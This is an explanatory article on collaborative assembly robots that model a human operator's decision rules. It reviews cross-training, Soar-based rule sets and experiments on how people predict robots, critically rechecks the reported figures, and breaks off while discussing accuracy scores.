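# Robots that use a human operator's decision model in collaborative work

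## What it means for a robot to share an operator's decision model

A collaborative robot, or cobot, shares a workspace with a person, and the two often work on the same product. Engineers can give such a robot a model of how its human partner decides which part to fit next, which jobs to leave to the robot, and when to accept help. The robot can use this model to anticipate the person's actions, plan its own share of the work, or decide as the person would. The research draws on robotics, the psychology of teams, and mathematical theories of choice, and many of its examples come from assembly work.

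Suppose an operator (the person who works with or supervises the robot) and a robot arm are building a product together at a bench. The parts can be fitted in several orders. The operator has just fitted one part and has two sensible choices for the next. Part A goes beside the part just fitted, but it is 60 cm from the operator's hand. Part B is only 20 cm away, but it goes elsewhere on the product. The arm must act in the meantime, and the right action depends on which part the operator takes.

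The choice set is the set of actions open to the operator at a given moment, here A and B. Real choice sets in assembly are often about this small. Höllerich (2025), in *Fluency in Dynamic Human-Robot Teaming with Intention Prediction*, examined recordings of people building toy-block structures and counted only the moves that brought a structure closer to completion. When builders had a choice, it was usually between two or three moves, though sometimes as many as eight when they were picking up a new block.

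A decision model is a rule or formula that gives the action someone will choose in a situation, or the probability of each action. "Operators take an adjoining part if there is one" is a decision model, and it picks out A. Many models reach the choice by way of a utility, a number that expresses how much the decision-maker prefers an outcome. Suppose an operator gives a part *w* points if it adjoins the last one and takes off one point for every 10 cm of reach:

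$$U = w\,a - \frac{d}{10}$$

Here *a* is 1 if the part adjoins and 0 if it does not, and *d* is the distance in centimetres. Part A scores *w* − 6 and part B scores −2, so this operator takes A whenever *w* is above 4. Someone who cares less about adjacency, with a *w* of 3, takes B. These numbers are invented, but working models have much the same form. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) simulates a person who repairs two broken devices with a robot's help. The person earns 100 points for finishing the whole job, loses 2 points for nearly every action, and gets a bonus of 10 for starting with the device they prefer. Some simulated people prefer the left device and others the right, and the robot initially gives each possibility a probability of one half.

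A policy maps situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Adding a rule such as "take the highest score" to any utility formula of this kind produces a policy, but the policy alone contains less information than the formula. An operator with a *w* of 5 and one with a *w* of 50 behave identically at this bench, so a robot that had only watched them here could not tell them apart. If part A were moved two metres away, the first operator would switch to B, while the second would still walk over to fetch A.

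The mental model is a broader concept than any of these. It is a person's or robot's internal picture of the task, the partner and what will happen next. Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes (2020), in *A Survey of Mental Modeling Techniques in Human–Robot Teaming*, trace the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind holds a "small-scale model" of reality and uses it to predict events. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) gives its robot a mental model made up of fixed general knowledge about objects and actions, a running estimate of where things are, and a list of what each action requires and brings about. It assumes that the human also has a picture of the world and of what the robot can do. Engineers can add a decision model of the operator as one component of the robot's mental model.

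### Choices of action, not paths of the hand

The decisions at issue include who does each job as well as the order of work. Höllerich describes one system whose users state beforehand which jobs they want, and another whose users can decline a job, which then passes to the robot. The operator also decides whether to ask the arm to hold something or struggle on alone. Some decisions involve risk, such as whether to fit part A immediately, when the joint beneath it may not have set, or to wait and certainly lose a minute.

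All of these differ from forecasting where the operator's hand will be half a second from now, which a robot also needs to do, mainly to avoid hitting anyone. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2025) separates short-horizon forecasts, which rely on fast streams of posture and force data, from long-horizon estimates of a person's goal, which need information about the task. According to the paper, a decision model lets the robot predict the next logical step in the work as well as the next movement.

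Höllerich tested whether seeing a builder's hands helps predict the next move, using human observers in place of a robot. Five colleagues watched animations of the block-building at half speed and wrote down which block the builder would pick up or put down next. Some animations showed only the blocks, and others added rough images of the hands, mostly without fingers, to imitate what a robot's camera can detect. Even without the hands, the observers were right more than 60% of the time, far above chance. Seeing the hands improved their predictions of where a block would go, but made no significant difference to their predictions of which block the builder would pick up. The sample was small, and the observers could stay silent when unsure, which inflates their accuracy. Still, the state of the half-built product seems to provide much of the information needed to predict the choice between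 A and B.

The formula above uses only adjacency and distance, but real operators respond to far more. In *What Affects Human Decision Making in Human–Robot Collaboration?*, Liu, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) reviewed 46 publications and extracted 24 factors. Some concern the human (trust, stress, skill), some the robot (its speed, its errors, whether it leads or follows), some the communication between them (the interface, the feedback) and some the surroundings (the complexity of the task, the layout of the workspace). Cognitive workload, the mental effort that the job demands, was the most studied, with 18 publications. That ranking is somewhat suspect because "cognitive workload" was one of the two phrases they searched for, alongside "human decision". They also left out papers that model decisions, and only one of the studies took place in a realistic setting. The review is therefore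 useful as a list of things that might shift an operator from A to B, but not for deciding how much weight to give any of them.

### Who models whom

The robot's own influence on the operator needs separate treatment. Tabrez and colleagues divide mental models into first-order, second-order and shared, a division that You and colleagues adopt.

In a first-order model, the operator acts without regard to the robot. The formula for *U* is first-order because nothing in it refers to the arm. A robot using such a model plans around the operator much as it would around a conveyor belt with an irregular schedule.

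A second-order model describes an operator who takes the robot's likely behaviour into account. Suppose part A lies right beside the robot's arm. The operator may want A fitted next but still reach for B, because they expect the robot to deal with A. A robot using the first-order formula would wrongly infer that the operator prefers short reaches.

In the repair task studied by You and colleagues, the choice between a first-order and a second-order model determines whether the work gets done at all. A broken device returns to service only if the human, carrying a new component, and the robot both perform the repair at the same place and time. A human who ignored the robot would have no reason to start, so You and colleagues conclude that first-order models will fail in many tasks of this kind. Second-order models are circular, however, because the human's behaviour depends on the robot's,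 which the engineer is still trying to work out. To get around this, You and colleagues temporarily assume that the human also controls the robot, then extract the human's part of the resulting plan.

Tabrez and colleagues use "second-order" in a slightly different sense, to mean that the robot estimates the human's mental model of the robot. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, proposed inferring that model from the person's actions. The two senses usually occur together, because predicting someone who takes the robot into account requires some idea of what they expect from it. But a robot might estimate what the operator thinks of its abilities only to explain itself better, without ever predicting the operator's choices.

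A shared mental model exists when all members of a team have compatible expectations about the task and about who will do what. At the bench, for example, the operator expects to fit B while the arm fetches A, and the robot's plan divides the work the same way. You and colleagues describe the idea more strictly, as team members reasoning in the same way, and they consider that assumption typically too strong when one of the team is human. Compatible expectations are a weaker requirement, since the operator and robot can weigh adjacency and distance quite differently and still agree on who takes A.

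*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neither the human nor the robot is likely to begin with a complete model in practice, but earlier methods have usually corrected only one side, with the robot learning from an expert human or the human from an expert robot. Scheutz, in *Computational Mechanisms for Mental Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, illustrates repair with a dialogue between two people. A commander with a map directs a searcher by radio through an unfamiliar building and mentions some steps, which the searcher assumes she is to climb. When the commander then tells her to turn right at the steps, the instruction conflicts with her assumption, and she asks whether she should stay off the steps. Scheutz argues that she could notice the conflict only because she had kept track of what she believed the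 commander's goal to be. A robot that stores its own plan but nothing about the operator's could not detect such a conflict.

### Three uses of one model

A robot can use a decision model of its operator to predict what the operator will do, to choose as the operator would, or to make its own choices easy for the operator to foresee. People who write about "human-like" robots tend to conflate these uses, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

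A robot can use an operator's decision rule to predict the operator's actions or to imitate them. If the operator always fits the adjoining part and the robot has learned this rule perfectly, it will predict that the operator reaches for A. If it also chooses by the same rule, it will reach for A too, and the two will collide over the part. Höllerich says a supportive robot must at least not start the same action as the human. A robot that chooses by the operator's rule will break this requirement unless something else divides the work.

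*A Decision-Making Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Sobhani, Smith and colleagues, describes a robot that runs the same two policies, one for distance and one for the order of the parts, once to reach its own decision and once to predict its partner's. A separate negotiation layer compares the results and suppresses the robot's choice if the partner seems about to take the same part. Sixteen people assembled a toy car with this robot, and also with the same arm controlled by a hidden human. The team found no significant differences between the two. Assembly took about 54 seconds with the model and 53 with the hidden human, and the robot picked 44% of the parts under the model and 46% under the human. Conflicts, in which the robot went for a part that the participant was taking or had just taken, averaged 0.15 per trial with the model and 0.08 with the human, or seven against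 four over 48 trials each. This is decent evidence that the robot chose much as a person would, at least for a car with seven parts where only the order of the four wheels could vary. None of these figures measures how often the robot correctly predicted its partner's next part.

Prediction has another weakness. A model fitted to recordings of operators working alone may predict their choices well, but once the robot arm starts fetching parts, the operators adjust to it and no longer work under the conditions in which they were recorded.

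When a robot is designed to be foreseeable, the person predicts the robot rather than the reverse. Susanto, Mayer and colleagues, in *Human-oriented Design of a Cognitive Control Unit for Self-Optimizing Robotic Assembly Cells*, showed 50 participants a simulated robot building with LEGO bricks and asked them to place the next brick where they expected the robot to put it. When the robot followed the most human-like set of assembly rules, the participants got 96.7% of the positions right. The robot did not predict the participants' actions, and they did not share the work with it. A robot can in principle be foreseeable without human-like rules, since an arm that always works from left to right is easy to anticipate after a few minutes and contains no model of anyone.

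A robot that predicts its operator very accurately may still be hard for that operator to follow if it revises its plan with every new prediction. For example, it might set off towards A, detect the operator's shoulder leaning, and veer to B. A robot that chooses exactly as the operator would may also surprise an operator who expects machine-like behavior, such as taking whatever is nearest the gripper. The operator's model of the robot can be just as mistaken as the robot's model, and You and colleagues remark that their three categories apply equally to both.

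A robot's behaviour can also be easy to foresee in two different senses. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) calls a motion predictable if an observer who knows the goal would have expected it, and legible if an observer who sees the motion can work out the goal. Robohub's *planning robot motions that humans can relate to* describes these as inferences in opposite directions, from goal to action and from action to goal. Suppose parts A and B lie close together as seen from the arm. An operator who knows the goal is A would expect a straight reach towards it, but for the first half of the way that motion could equally be a reach towards B. A path that swings out wide on A's side reveals the goal sooner but is less expected. The paper's experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict. The same distinction applies to the robot's choice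 of part. An operator who knows that the robot means to finish the left side first may easily guess that it will take A, while one who has only seen it take A may not know what it is trying to finish.

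## Why a shared decision model might help, and when it might not

The main argument for a shared decision model is that it helps the robot and the operator predict each other's actions. At the assembly bench, the arm has to start moving before the operator has visibly chosen between part A and part B. If the robot can predict that the operator will take A, it can fetch B straight away, and an operator who expects this can reach for A without looking up. With these predictions, they need fewer messages to coordinate, spend less time waiting for each other, and seldom go for the same part. Each can also notice when the other does something unexpected. If the operator picks up a part that the robot's model gave a 2% probability of being chosen, something may be wrong, and the robot can ask about it before the operator fits the part.

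Very little of this is true by definition. Two partners who foresee each other perfectly, and who each leave the other's part alone, will not reach for the same one. The rest consists of empirical claims, and an experiment could show any of them to be false:

- The robot's model still predicts the operator well enough once the operator has begun to adapt to the arm.
- The operator comes to foresee the robot too.
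- Partners who can foresee each other really do talk and wait less. An operator might go on checking out of caution, however predictable the arm is.
- Less waiting leads to faster or better work.
- A surprising choice usually means a mistake, rather than a change of preference or a poor model.

### What research on human teams found

Robotics took this argument from the psychology of teams. *Shared mental models in expert team decision making* (Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse, 1993) proposed that shared mental models explain why expert teams can often coordinate without talking. In Bisbey et al.'s example of a surgical team, the nurses and physicians are experts in different roles, but a shared mental model lets them anticipate each other's needs and know whom to turn to when a problem arises. Without one, a team may miss the signs of a problem or skip steps in a procedure. The nurse in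 this example does not need to make decisions the way the surgeon would.

*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies of team cognition, the way a team's knowledge is organised and spread among its members. Some of these studies measured how similar the members' mental models were. Typically, each member rated how closely pairs of task concepts were related, and a program calculated how much the members' answers overlapped. Others measured accuracy by comparing the members' answers with an expert's. A separate group of studies looked at divided knowledge, where members know different things and know whom to ask. Many studies had people rate their own team on a questionnaire. Performance measures ranged from simulation scores to supervisors' opinions.

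*The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) repeated the analysis with 128 studies. The table shows the correlations with team performance from both analyses, corrected for unreliable measurement.

| What the studies measured | DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus | Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Team cognition of any kind | .38 | .35 |
| Similar or accurate mental models | .32 | .39 |
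| Knowledge divided among members | .44 | .29 |

A correlation of .35 is useful but modest. If both quantities follow a bell curve, a team in the top half for cognition has about a 61% chance of being in the top half for performance, against 50% if the two were unrelated. The 2010 figure was .44 when performance was rated subjectively but .31 when it was measured objectively. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus suggest that raters may partly be rewarding signs of good team cognition.

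The lower two rows matter more for robots because they concern whether partners should know the same things or different things. Divided knowledge looked better in 2010, but similar knowledge looked better in 2017, when there were twice as many studies. Because the ranking reversed as studies were added, it is a poor basis for designing a robot.

The results for assembly are less encouraging still. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus grouped assembly teams with sports and combat teams as "action teams", whose members have to coordinate physical actions, and expected similar and accurate mental models to matter most there. These models did correlate more strongly with teamwork itself, such as planning and coordination, in action teams (.33) than in decision-making teams (.15). But their correlation with performance was only .25 in action teams, compared with .40 in decision-making teams and .52 in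 project teams.

Correlations also don't show whether compatible mental models improve teamwork or whether working well together makes people's models compatible, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus expect both to happen. The studies measured what team members knew or believed, but hardly ever the rule a member would use to choose between two actions, which is what a decision model contains. Two operators could agree exactly on how closely wheels and axles are related and still fit them in a different order. The evidence from human teams therefore supports compatible expectations, but supports a decision model shared by robot and operator only by analogy.

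### Swapping roles with the robot

Human teams sometimes build shared expectations by cross-training, in which members learn each other's jobs by doing them. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) tried this with a robot. In their task, a person places screws in three positions and the robot drills each one. Even in a task this simple, some people want to place all the screws before any drilling starts, while others want each screw drilled before they place the next.

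The robot represented the task as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of decisions made in sequence. The model has a set of states *s* (which screws are in place and which the robot has drilled) and a set of robot actions *a*. The transition probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the chance that the bench will be in state *s′* after the robot takes action *a* in state *s*. Since the person's next move is the only source of uncertainty, *T* amounts to a table of how often the person makes each move, without the reasons for those moves. The reward *R*(*s*, *a*) is a score for each robot action, and the robot's policy is to choose the actions that bring the most reward over the whole task.

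Training took place in a simulated workspace and alternated between two phases. In the forward phase, the person placed screws and the robot drilled, as they would in the real job. The robot counted the person's moves and updated *T*. Suppose an engineer's initial guess counts as four imaginary observations, two for each of two possible moves. If the person then makes the same move three times in a row, the robot's estimate of that move's probability rises from 2/4 to 5/7, or about 71%.

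In the rotation phase, they swapped jobs. The robot placed the screws, picking its moves at random according to *T*, so it imitated the person's own habits. The person drilled, and for each drilling action the robot raised the corresponding reward by a fixed amount *r*:

$$R(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + r$$

The robot then recalculated its policy, and the cycle began again. The robot learned what to expect from the person during the forward phase, and during the rotation phase it learned what the person expected from whoever does the drilling. The person could also adapt to the robot.

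Nikolaidis and Shah recruited 36 people at MIT and randomly assigned them to cross-training or a comparison condition. In the comparison condition, the person placed screws in every round and rated each robot action as good, neutral or bad, and the robot used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to learn from these ratings. In both groups, the robot started with a policy that clearly conflicted with how the participant had said they liked to work. After training, everyone did the task with a real industrial arm.

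| Average result | Cross-training | Rating the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's drilling choices that matched the participant's preference | 96% | 75% |
| Time when person and robot were both moving | 5.44 s | 3.18 s |
| Time the person spent waiting | 7.19 s | 10.17 s |
| Time the robot spent waiting | 4.61 s | 9.22 s |
| Agreement with "I trusted Abbie [the robot] to do the right thing at the right time" (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 2.82 |

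All of these differences were statistically significant. The paper describes the drop in the person's waiting time as 41%, but the averages give a drop of 29%. (The comparison group waited 41% longer than the cross-training group, which is a different calculation.)

The 96% measures whether the robot did what the person wanted, so it says nothing about whether the robot could predict the person. For that, Nikolaidis and Shah used the entropy rate, a measure of the robot's uncertainty about the person's next move:

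$$H = -\sum_{s} \mu(s) \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,\log T(s,\pi(s),s')$$

Here π(*s*) is the action the person wants the robot to take in state *s*, and μ(*s*) is how often that state occurs. If the robot is certain of every move, *H* is zero. In the example with the imaginary observations, the uncertainty about that one choice falls from 1 bit to 0.86 bits. Entropy fell significantly further with cross-training, although this comparison covers only the 28 participants who kept the same preference throughout.

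The experiment provides some direct support for the claim that foresight reduces waiting. Some participants stood idle because they were unsure what the robot would do next, and others because the robot had not learned their preference. But the timing results come from only 20 participants, those who said they liked to place one screw while the robot drilled another. Also, people in the cross-training group showed the robot what to do, whereas people in the other group could only say whether it had done well. A demonstration contains much more information than a rating, and that alone might explain cross-training's better results. A robot that asked participants for their preferred order at the start might have done just as well, since all of them had already written it down.

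Nikolaidis and Shah also did not analyse how long the job took, because that depended too much on each person's preferred method. Their study therefore did not test whether less waiting made the work faster. Banitalebi Dehkordi, Mansy and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability in Human-Robot Teaming*, mention an earlier experiment in which people found the work more fluent when the robot anticipated its partner, but efficiency did not detectably improve.

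People can also have mistaken expectations of the robot that no model of the person will fix, but feedback can help correct them. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025), 150 people taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle by showing it combinations of coloured shapes. They also stated in words what they meant to teach. If someone meant to teach "different shapes and colors" but showed three colours and only two shapes, the robot learned only about colours. Participants taught better when the feedback compared their intention with what the robot had learned than when it covered only the robot's performance, or when they got no feedback.

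### Does a surprising choice mean a mistake?

Eight of the 36 people in the cross-training experiment changed their preferred method during training. Within the cross-training group, the robot's final uncertainty differed significantly between those who switched and those who did not. Nikolaidis and Shah concluded that entropy might reveal changes in behaviour or operator mistakes. *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015) also discusses it as a way to assess human errors. The finding supports using entropy to detect changes in behaviour, but not mistakes, because the people who switched had simply changed their minds. A robot that treated every such change as an error would soon annoy its operator.

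In other proposals, the robot compares what the operator seems to believe with what it knows. Scheutz describes a rule that has a robot tell its teammates any fact that would correct their false beliefs, but had tested the system only in simple interactions. Mayershofer, Batti and colleagues suggest in *Enhancing Human-Robot Connection in Space Teleoperation through Shared Mental Model Creation* that a robot could notice when a distant operator misunderstands the robot's surroundings or abilities. They present a design with a worked example and leave validation for later. Of the claimed benefits, catching mistakes early therefore has the least evidence.

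### A partner that makes the same mistakes

A more basic problem with catching mistakes this way is that the robot shares the operator's errors of judgment. Suppose part A rests on a glued joint and, one time in five, the operator misjudges whether the glue has set. A robot that applies the operator's rule to the same information will misjudge the same joints, so the two will work together smoothly but produce faulty products. A partner who is also wrong one time in five, but independently of the operator, would share the operator's mistake in only 4% of cases. The two would disagree in another 32%, which would give them a reason to check.

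A robot that watches for surprises will notice when the operator makes an unusual mistake, but not a habitual one. If the operator always fits part A too early, an accurate model will predict it, so the robot will see nothing unusual. If the robot also makes decisions as the operator would, it cannot contribute knowledge that the operator lacks.

If you know how someone decides, you can also work out where they are likely to be wrong. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with an AI adviser on a screen rather than a robot. Participants judged from five facts about a person, such as age, occupation and years of education, whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The adviser was a statistical model trained on real income data, so it did not imitate the participant. The researchers built a separate model of each participant's decisions and used it only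 to estimate when that participant was likely to be right.

The researchers first recorded 20 decisions by each participant and fitted a decision tree, a branching set of yes-or-no questions that reproduces those decisions as closely as possible. They turned the tree into "if this, then that" rules, which the participant could edit. In a preliminary study with 30 people, the unedited rules predicted 77.5% of participants' later decisions and the edited rules predicted 80.7%, but the difference was not significant.

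For each new case, the system then found the ten most similar cases with known answers and used the rules to predict what the participant would have said about each. The estimated chance that the participant would be right, which Ma and colleagues call the correctness likelihood (*CL*), was

$$CL = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[w_i c_i + (1-w_i)\times 0.5\right], \qquad w_i = \frac{2}{2+d_i}$$

where *N* is ten, *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the predicted answer to similar case *i* was correct and 0 if it was not, and *d<sub>i</sub>* measures how much that case differs from the new one. An identical case counts fully. At a distance of 2, the weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is one half, so a correct answer adds 0.75 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.25. Very distant cases add about 0.5 either way, which is no better than a guess.

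In the preliminary study, comparing this estimate with the adviser's own confidence correctly identified whether to trust the person or the adviser in 76% of the cases where only one of them was correct. Using the adviser's confidence alone did so in 67%. In another small test, people's own confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, so it was no substitute for the estimate.

The main experiment had 289 valid participants in five groups. People working alone were right 72.1% of the time, and the adviser alone was right 70% of the time. Showing people the adviser's answer and its confidence made no difference (72.0%). Three designs used the estimate of the person's correctness as well:

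- Displaying both likelihoods side by side gave 75.8%.
- Asking for the person's answer before showing the advice, but only when the person was the more likely to be right, gave 76.7%.
- Hiding the adviser's answer in those same cases, and showing only its reasoning, gave 75.4%.

Only the design that changed the order was significantly better (at the 5% level) than showing the adviser's confidence. The benefit came mainly from people following the adviser less when it was wrong.

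Ma and colleagues attribute the small gains to how much the participants and the adviser had in common. Unaided participants already got about 80% of the cases that the adviser got right, so it had little to add. That is only part of the explanation, because their figures imply that unaided participants also got slightly more than half of the adviser's wrong cases right. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would therefore have scored about 86%, and even the best design achieved only a third of that possible improvement. The estimates were imperfect, and a quarter of the people who saw the two likelihoods said they ignored them.

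The experiment shows that a model of someone's decisions can help to correct them, but only when combined with an adviser that makes different mistakes and a stock of similar cases with known answers. Without those cases, the rules would have predicted what the participant would say, but not whether it was true. A factory might get such answers from inspection records, if those records show which choices led to which faults. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge the risk that a system that underestimates a person may lead them to give up a correct judgement for bad advice.

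### When each side is right

Whether a shared decision model helps depends largely on whether the choice has a right answer. If the left side of a product can be assembled before or after the right side with the same result, there is no error for the robot to catch. It may as well follow the operator's preference, since the two only need to expect the same order. The screws in the cross-training experiment were an example. But the operator can be wrong about whether glue has set. In that case, the robot is more useful if it has different information, for example from a sensor that measures the joint, and does not weigh that information exactly as the operator would.

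Foresight is also more useful when the partners have few other ways to coordinate. In *Conditioning team cognition*, Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021) analysed 107 studies of human teams and found that the correlation between team cognition and performance ranged from .22 to .42, depending on the kind of team. They argue that team cognition matters most where little else supports the work. People in the same room can see what the others are doing and correct misunderstandings quickly, whereas scattered teams depend more on compatible expectations. By that reasoning, an operator with a clear view of the arm and a fixed order of work has little to gain from a shared model, while astronauts who command robots on the ground from the International Space Station have more to gain. Mayershofer and colleagues report that in one such experiment, a humanoid robot offered so many commands that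 choosing the right one was hard. They propose that the robot should estimate the astronaut's goal and recommend commands that fit it.

However, the correlation was highest, at .42, in teams whose members differed in characteristics such as gender and culture. A human and a robot differ far more than that, so shared expectations might be valuable even when they work close together, although this extrapolates a long way from a finding about people.

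An engineer can often avoid choosing between agreement and a second opinion by having the robot use the operator's decision model only to predict what the operator will do, and judge the work by a separate standard. At the bench, the robot would predict that the operator is about to fit part A, detect that the glue is still soft, and say so before the operator reaches for the part. When the glue has set, it would fetch part B. This works only if the robot predicts the operator well and has an independent way to tell a good choice from a bad one. With a new operator whose habits it hasn't learned, the robot would do better to ask which part they want. If the robot has no better information about the joint than the operator does, the model can still help it stay out of the way, but the robot has no grounds for correcting the operator.

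## Encoding rules that people follow in assembly

Engineers can give a robot a model of its operator's choices by watching people work and writing down the regularities they find. They usually express these as production rules, which pair a condition with an action, as in "if a part adjoins one already in place, fit it before the others". A cognitive architecture is a program that stores such rules and applies them in a way that imitates human thinking. Engineers at RWTH Aachen University in Germany used an architecture called Soar to control an assembly robot. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory used another, ACT-R, to help a robot work out why a human teammate had done something unexpected.

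### How Soar selects an action

Soar keeps a description of the current situation in working memory. At the bench, this would include which parts are in place, which are available, and which one the operator fitted last. A separate memory holds the production rules. As *Soar (cognitive architecture)* explains, the program continually compares the rules' conditions with the contents of working memory. When a rule's conditions match, the rule "fires", meaning its action takes effect. Unlike most systems of this kind, Soar fires all the matching rules at once.

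In Soar, some rules propose candidate actions and others add preferences among them, so a single rule rarely settles what the robot does. (Soar calls a candidate action an "operator", a term unrelated to the human operator.) A preference can rank one candidate above another, mark one as the best or worst, or exclude one. It can also mark several candidates as equally good, in which case Soar picks one at random.

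Sometimes the preferences do not produce a decision. Two candidates may both be acceptable with nothing to rank them, or one rule may favour the first while another favours the second. In Soar, this is an impasse, and the system responds by setting up the smaller problem of finding out which candidate is better. It might simulate each action and compare the results. It can then store the answer as a new rule so that the same impasse does not arise again.

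The Aachen robot's control program, the cognitive control unit, handles difficulties in a similar way. According to *User-Centered Design of a Cognitive Control Unit for a Self-Optimizing Assembly System* (Susanto, 2014), it first looks for a solution that follows directly from its rules. If there is none, it breaks the problem into parts that the rules can solve. If that fails too, the operator supplies the missing knowledge. The unit can also wait, for example until the conveyor delivers another component. In 2014, storing whole solutions as new rules was still only a plan.

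### From human builders to robot rules

The unit receives a computer drawing of the finished product and plans the assembly itself. In *Flexible and Adaptive Planning for Human-Robot Interaction in Self-Optimizing Assembly Cells*, Faber, Petruck and colleagues describe the equipment it controls: a six-axis arm with a three-finger gripper, a circular conveyor that brings the components, and a buffer area for parts the robot will need later. The robot does most of the assembly, while the operator supervises and takes over the steps the robot cannot manage.

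The unit has three levels of knowledge. The first is a physical constraint: the arm lowers components from above, so it can place one only when everything directly beneath it is in place. The second consists of basic hand movements (reach, grasp, move, position and release) from a catalogue that industrial engineers use to time manual work. These two levels are enough to build the product but leave the order of assembly largely undetermined, so the third adds the order that people tend to follow.

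To find that order, Mayer, Odenthal and colleagues studied 16 people and checked the results with a separate group of 25. Susanto describes how Mayer's team had participants build a LEGO model from a drawing, and lists three rules that came out of this work:

1. The first brick goes in a left corner of the model.
2. If possible, each new brick goes next to one already in place.
3. The structure goes up in layers.

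Susanto does not report how often people followed each rule. This matters a lot for the second rule, because "if possible" could describe a habit that builders followed 95% of the time or only 60%. The third rule is probably not specific to the Aachen participants, because adults who copied block structures in other research also worked layer by layer from the bottom.

Mayer and colleagues then tested how well different combinations of the rules predicted human building. Susanto reports that the score came from the probability that each simulation gave to the placements people made. For example, if a brick could go in any of five positions, a simulation with only the physical rule gives each position a probability of 20%. If the human rules narrow the choice to two equally likely positions, and the builder chooses one of them, that placement has a probability of 50%. Over three such placements,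 the probability of the whole sequence rises from 0.8% to 12.5%. But if a rule excludes a position the builder chose, that placement has a probability of zero, and so does the whole sequence.

The simulation with all the rules predicted people best. This result is about how well the robot can predict the person, and it is encouraging for rules that fit in three lines. However, these people were building without a robot and might build differently beside one.

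### The rules at the bench

In the choice between part A and part B, working memory would record that A adjoins the last part fitted and that B goes elsewhere. Suppose both have the support they need beneath them, so the physical rule allows either. If B would stand apart from everything built so far, the neighbour rule ranks A first, and Soar selects A. It does so even though A is farther away, because none of the rules includes distance. In the formula for *U*, this would be like making *w* so large that no reach could outweigh it. The rules would therefore mispredict the operator with a *w* of 3, who takes the closer part, B.

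The outcome also depends on how the rules are worded. The Aachen neighbour rule covers parts that touch any brick in place, not just the last one. If B touches a part the operator fitted earlier, both A and B satisfy the rule, so it does not distinguish between them. If A also belongs to the next layer up, while B would help finish the current one, the layer rule selects B. But if B touches nothing, the neighbour rule favours A and the layer rule favours B, and the conflict remains unless an engineer has decided which rule takes priority.

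Mayer's team tried several answers to the question of priority. They created nine rule sets in all, and Susanto used four of them to find out which made a robot easiest for people to predict:

- **No human rules.** The robot chose at random among the positions that were physically possible.
- **Loose rules.** The robot combined the neighbour and layer rules, but could still place a neighbouring brick in a different layer.
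- **Strict rules.** The robot placed only neighbouring bricks within the same layer.
- **Human sequences.** The robot built in the order that people had used for the same models.

Susanto describes the last set as having the most human-oriented rules, but it came from a study in which only three people built the same models used in the experiment. It is therefore closer to a record of human behaviour than to a general rule that a robot could apply to something new.

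### Predicting a simulated robot

In both of Susanto's experiments, people predicted what a simulated robot on a screen would do. The first was the LEGO experiment described earlier. Half of its 50 participants came from Asia and half from Europe. Each watched the robot place five or seven bricks and then placed the next one by hand, while a light sensor helped to time the response. They each did this 48 times, and after each attempt they rated how demanding the task was and judged whether the robot had followed a strategy or acted randomly.

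Participants took an average of 5.3 seconds to make a correct prediction when the robot used human sequences, significantly less than with each of the other three sets. They were slowest with the loose rules, at 6.4 seconds. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the workload at 2.2 with human sequences and 2.6 with no human rules. This small difference was the only significant one in workload between any two sets.

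The second experiment, with 60 German and Indonesian participants aged 20 to 60, dropped the loose rules and added a real product, a carburettor. The table shows the main results from the thesis, including an accuracy score explained below.

| | No human rules | Loose rules | Strict rules | Human sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment, bricks** | | | | |
| Judged to have a strategy | 36% | 49% | 49% | 81% |
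| Accuracy score | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| **Second experiment, bricks** | | | | |
| Time to predict | 5.7 s | – | 6.1 s | 4.3 s |
| Judged to have a strategy | 29% | – | 43% | 82% |
| Accuracy score | 0.54 | – | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| **Second experiment, carburettor** | | | | |
| Time to predict | 12.3 s | – | 11.4 s | 10.3 s |
| Judged to have a strategy | 56% | – | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy score | 0.68 | – | 0.62 | 0.69 |

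With bricks, human sequences were significantly faster to predict than the strict rules, but the difference from no human rules was not quite significant (p = 0.067). With the carburettor, they were significantly faster to predict than both. The 11.4 seconds for the strict rules looks like an error, because the carburettor times average more than 12 seconds in every age group and nationality.

Workload ratings for bricks differed significantly between the sets, and human sequences had the lowest rating at 1.5, but Susanto did not test which sets differed from which. For the carburettor, the sets had no detectable effect on workload (p = 0.929), and human sequences averaged 2.0, almost the same as the overall average for that task. Nationality made a much larger difference, with Indonesian participants rating the carburettor task at 2.7 and Germans at 1.4.

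In both experiments, neither the loose nor the strict written rules led to significantly faster predictions than no human rules. The clear gains in speed came from human sequences. More people thought that a robot with the written rules had a strategy, but they apparently could not work it out quickly enough to benefit.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Susanto and colleagues report 96.7% accuracy for human sequences in the first experiment. For the same rule set in the second experiment, they report 98.4% with bricks and 96.1% with the carburettor. The data in Susanto's thesis show that none of these figures is a share of correct predictions, although Susanto and colleagues describe the 96.7% as the share of positions that participants got right.

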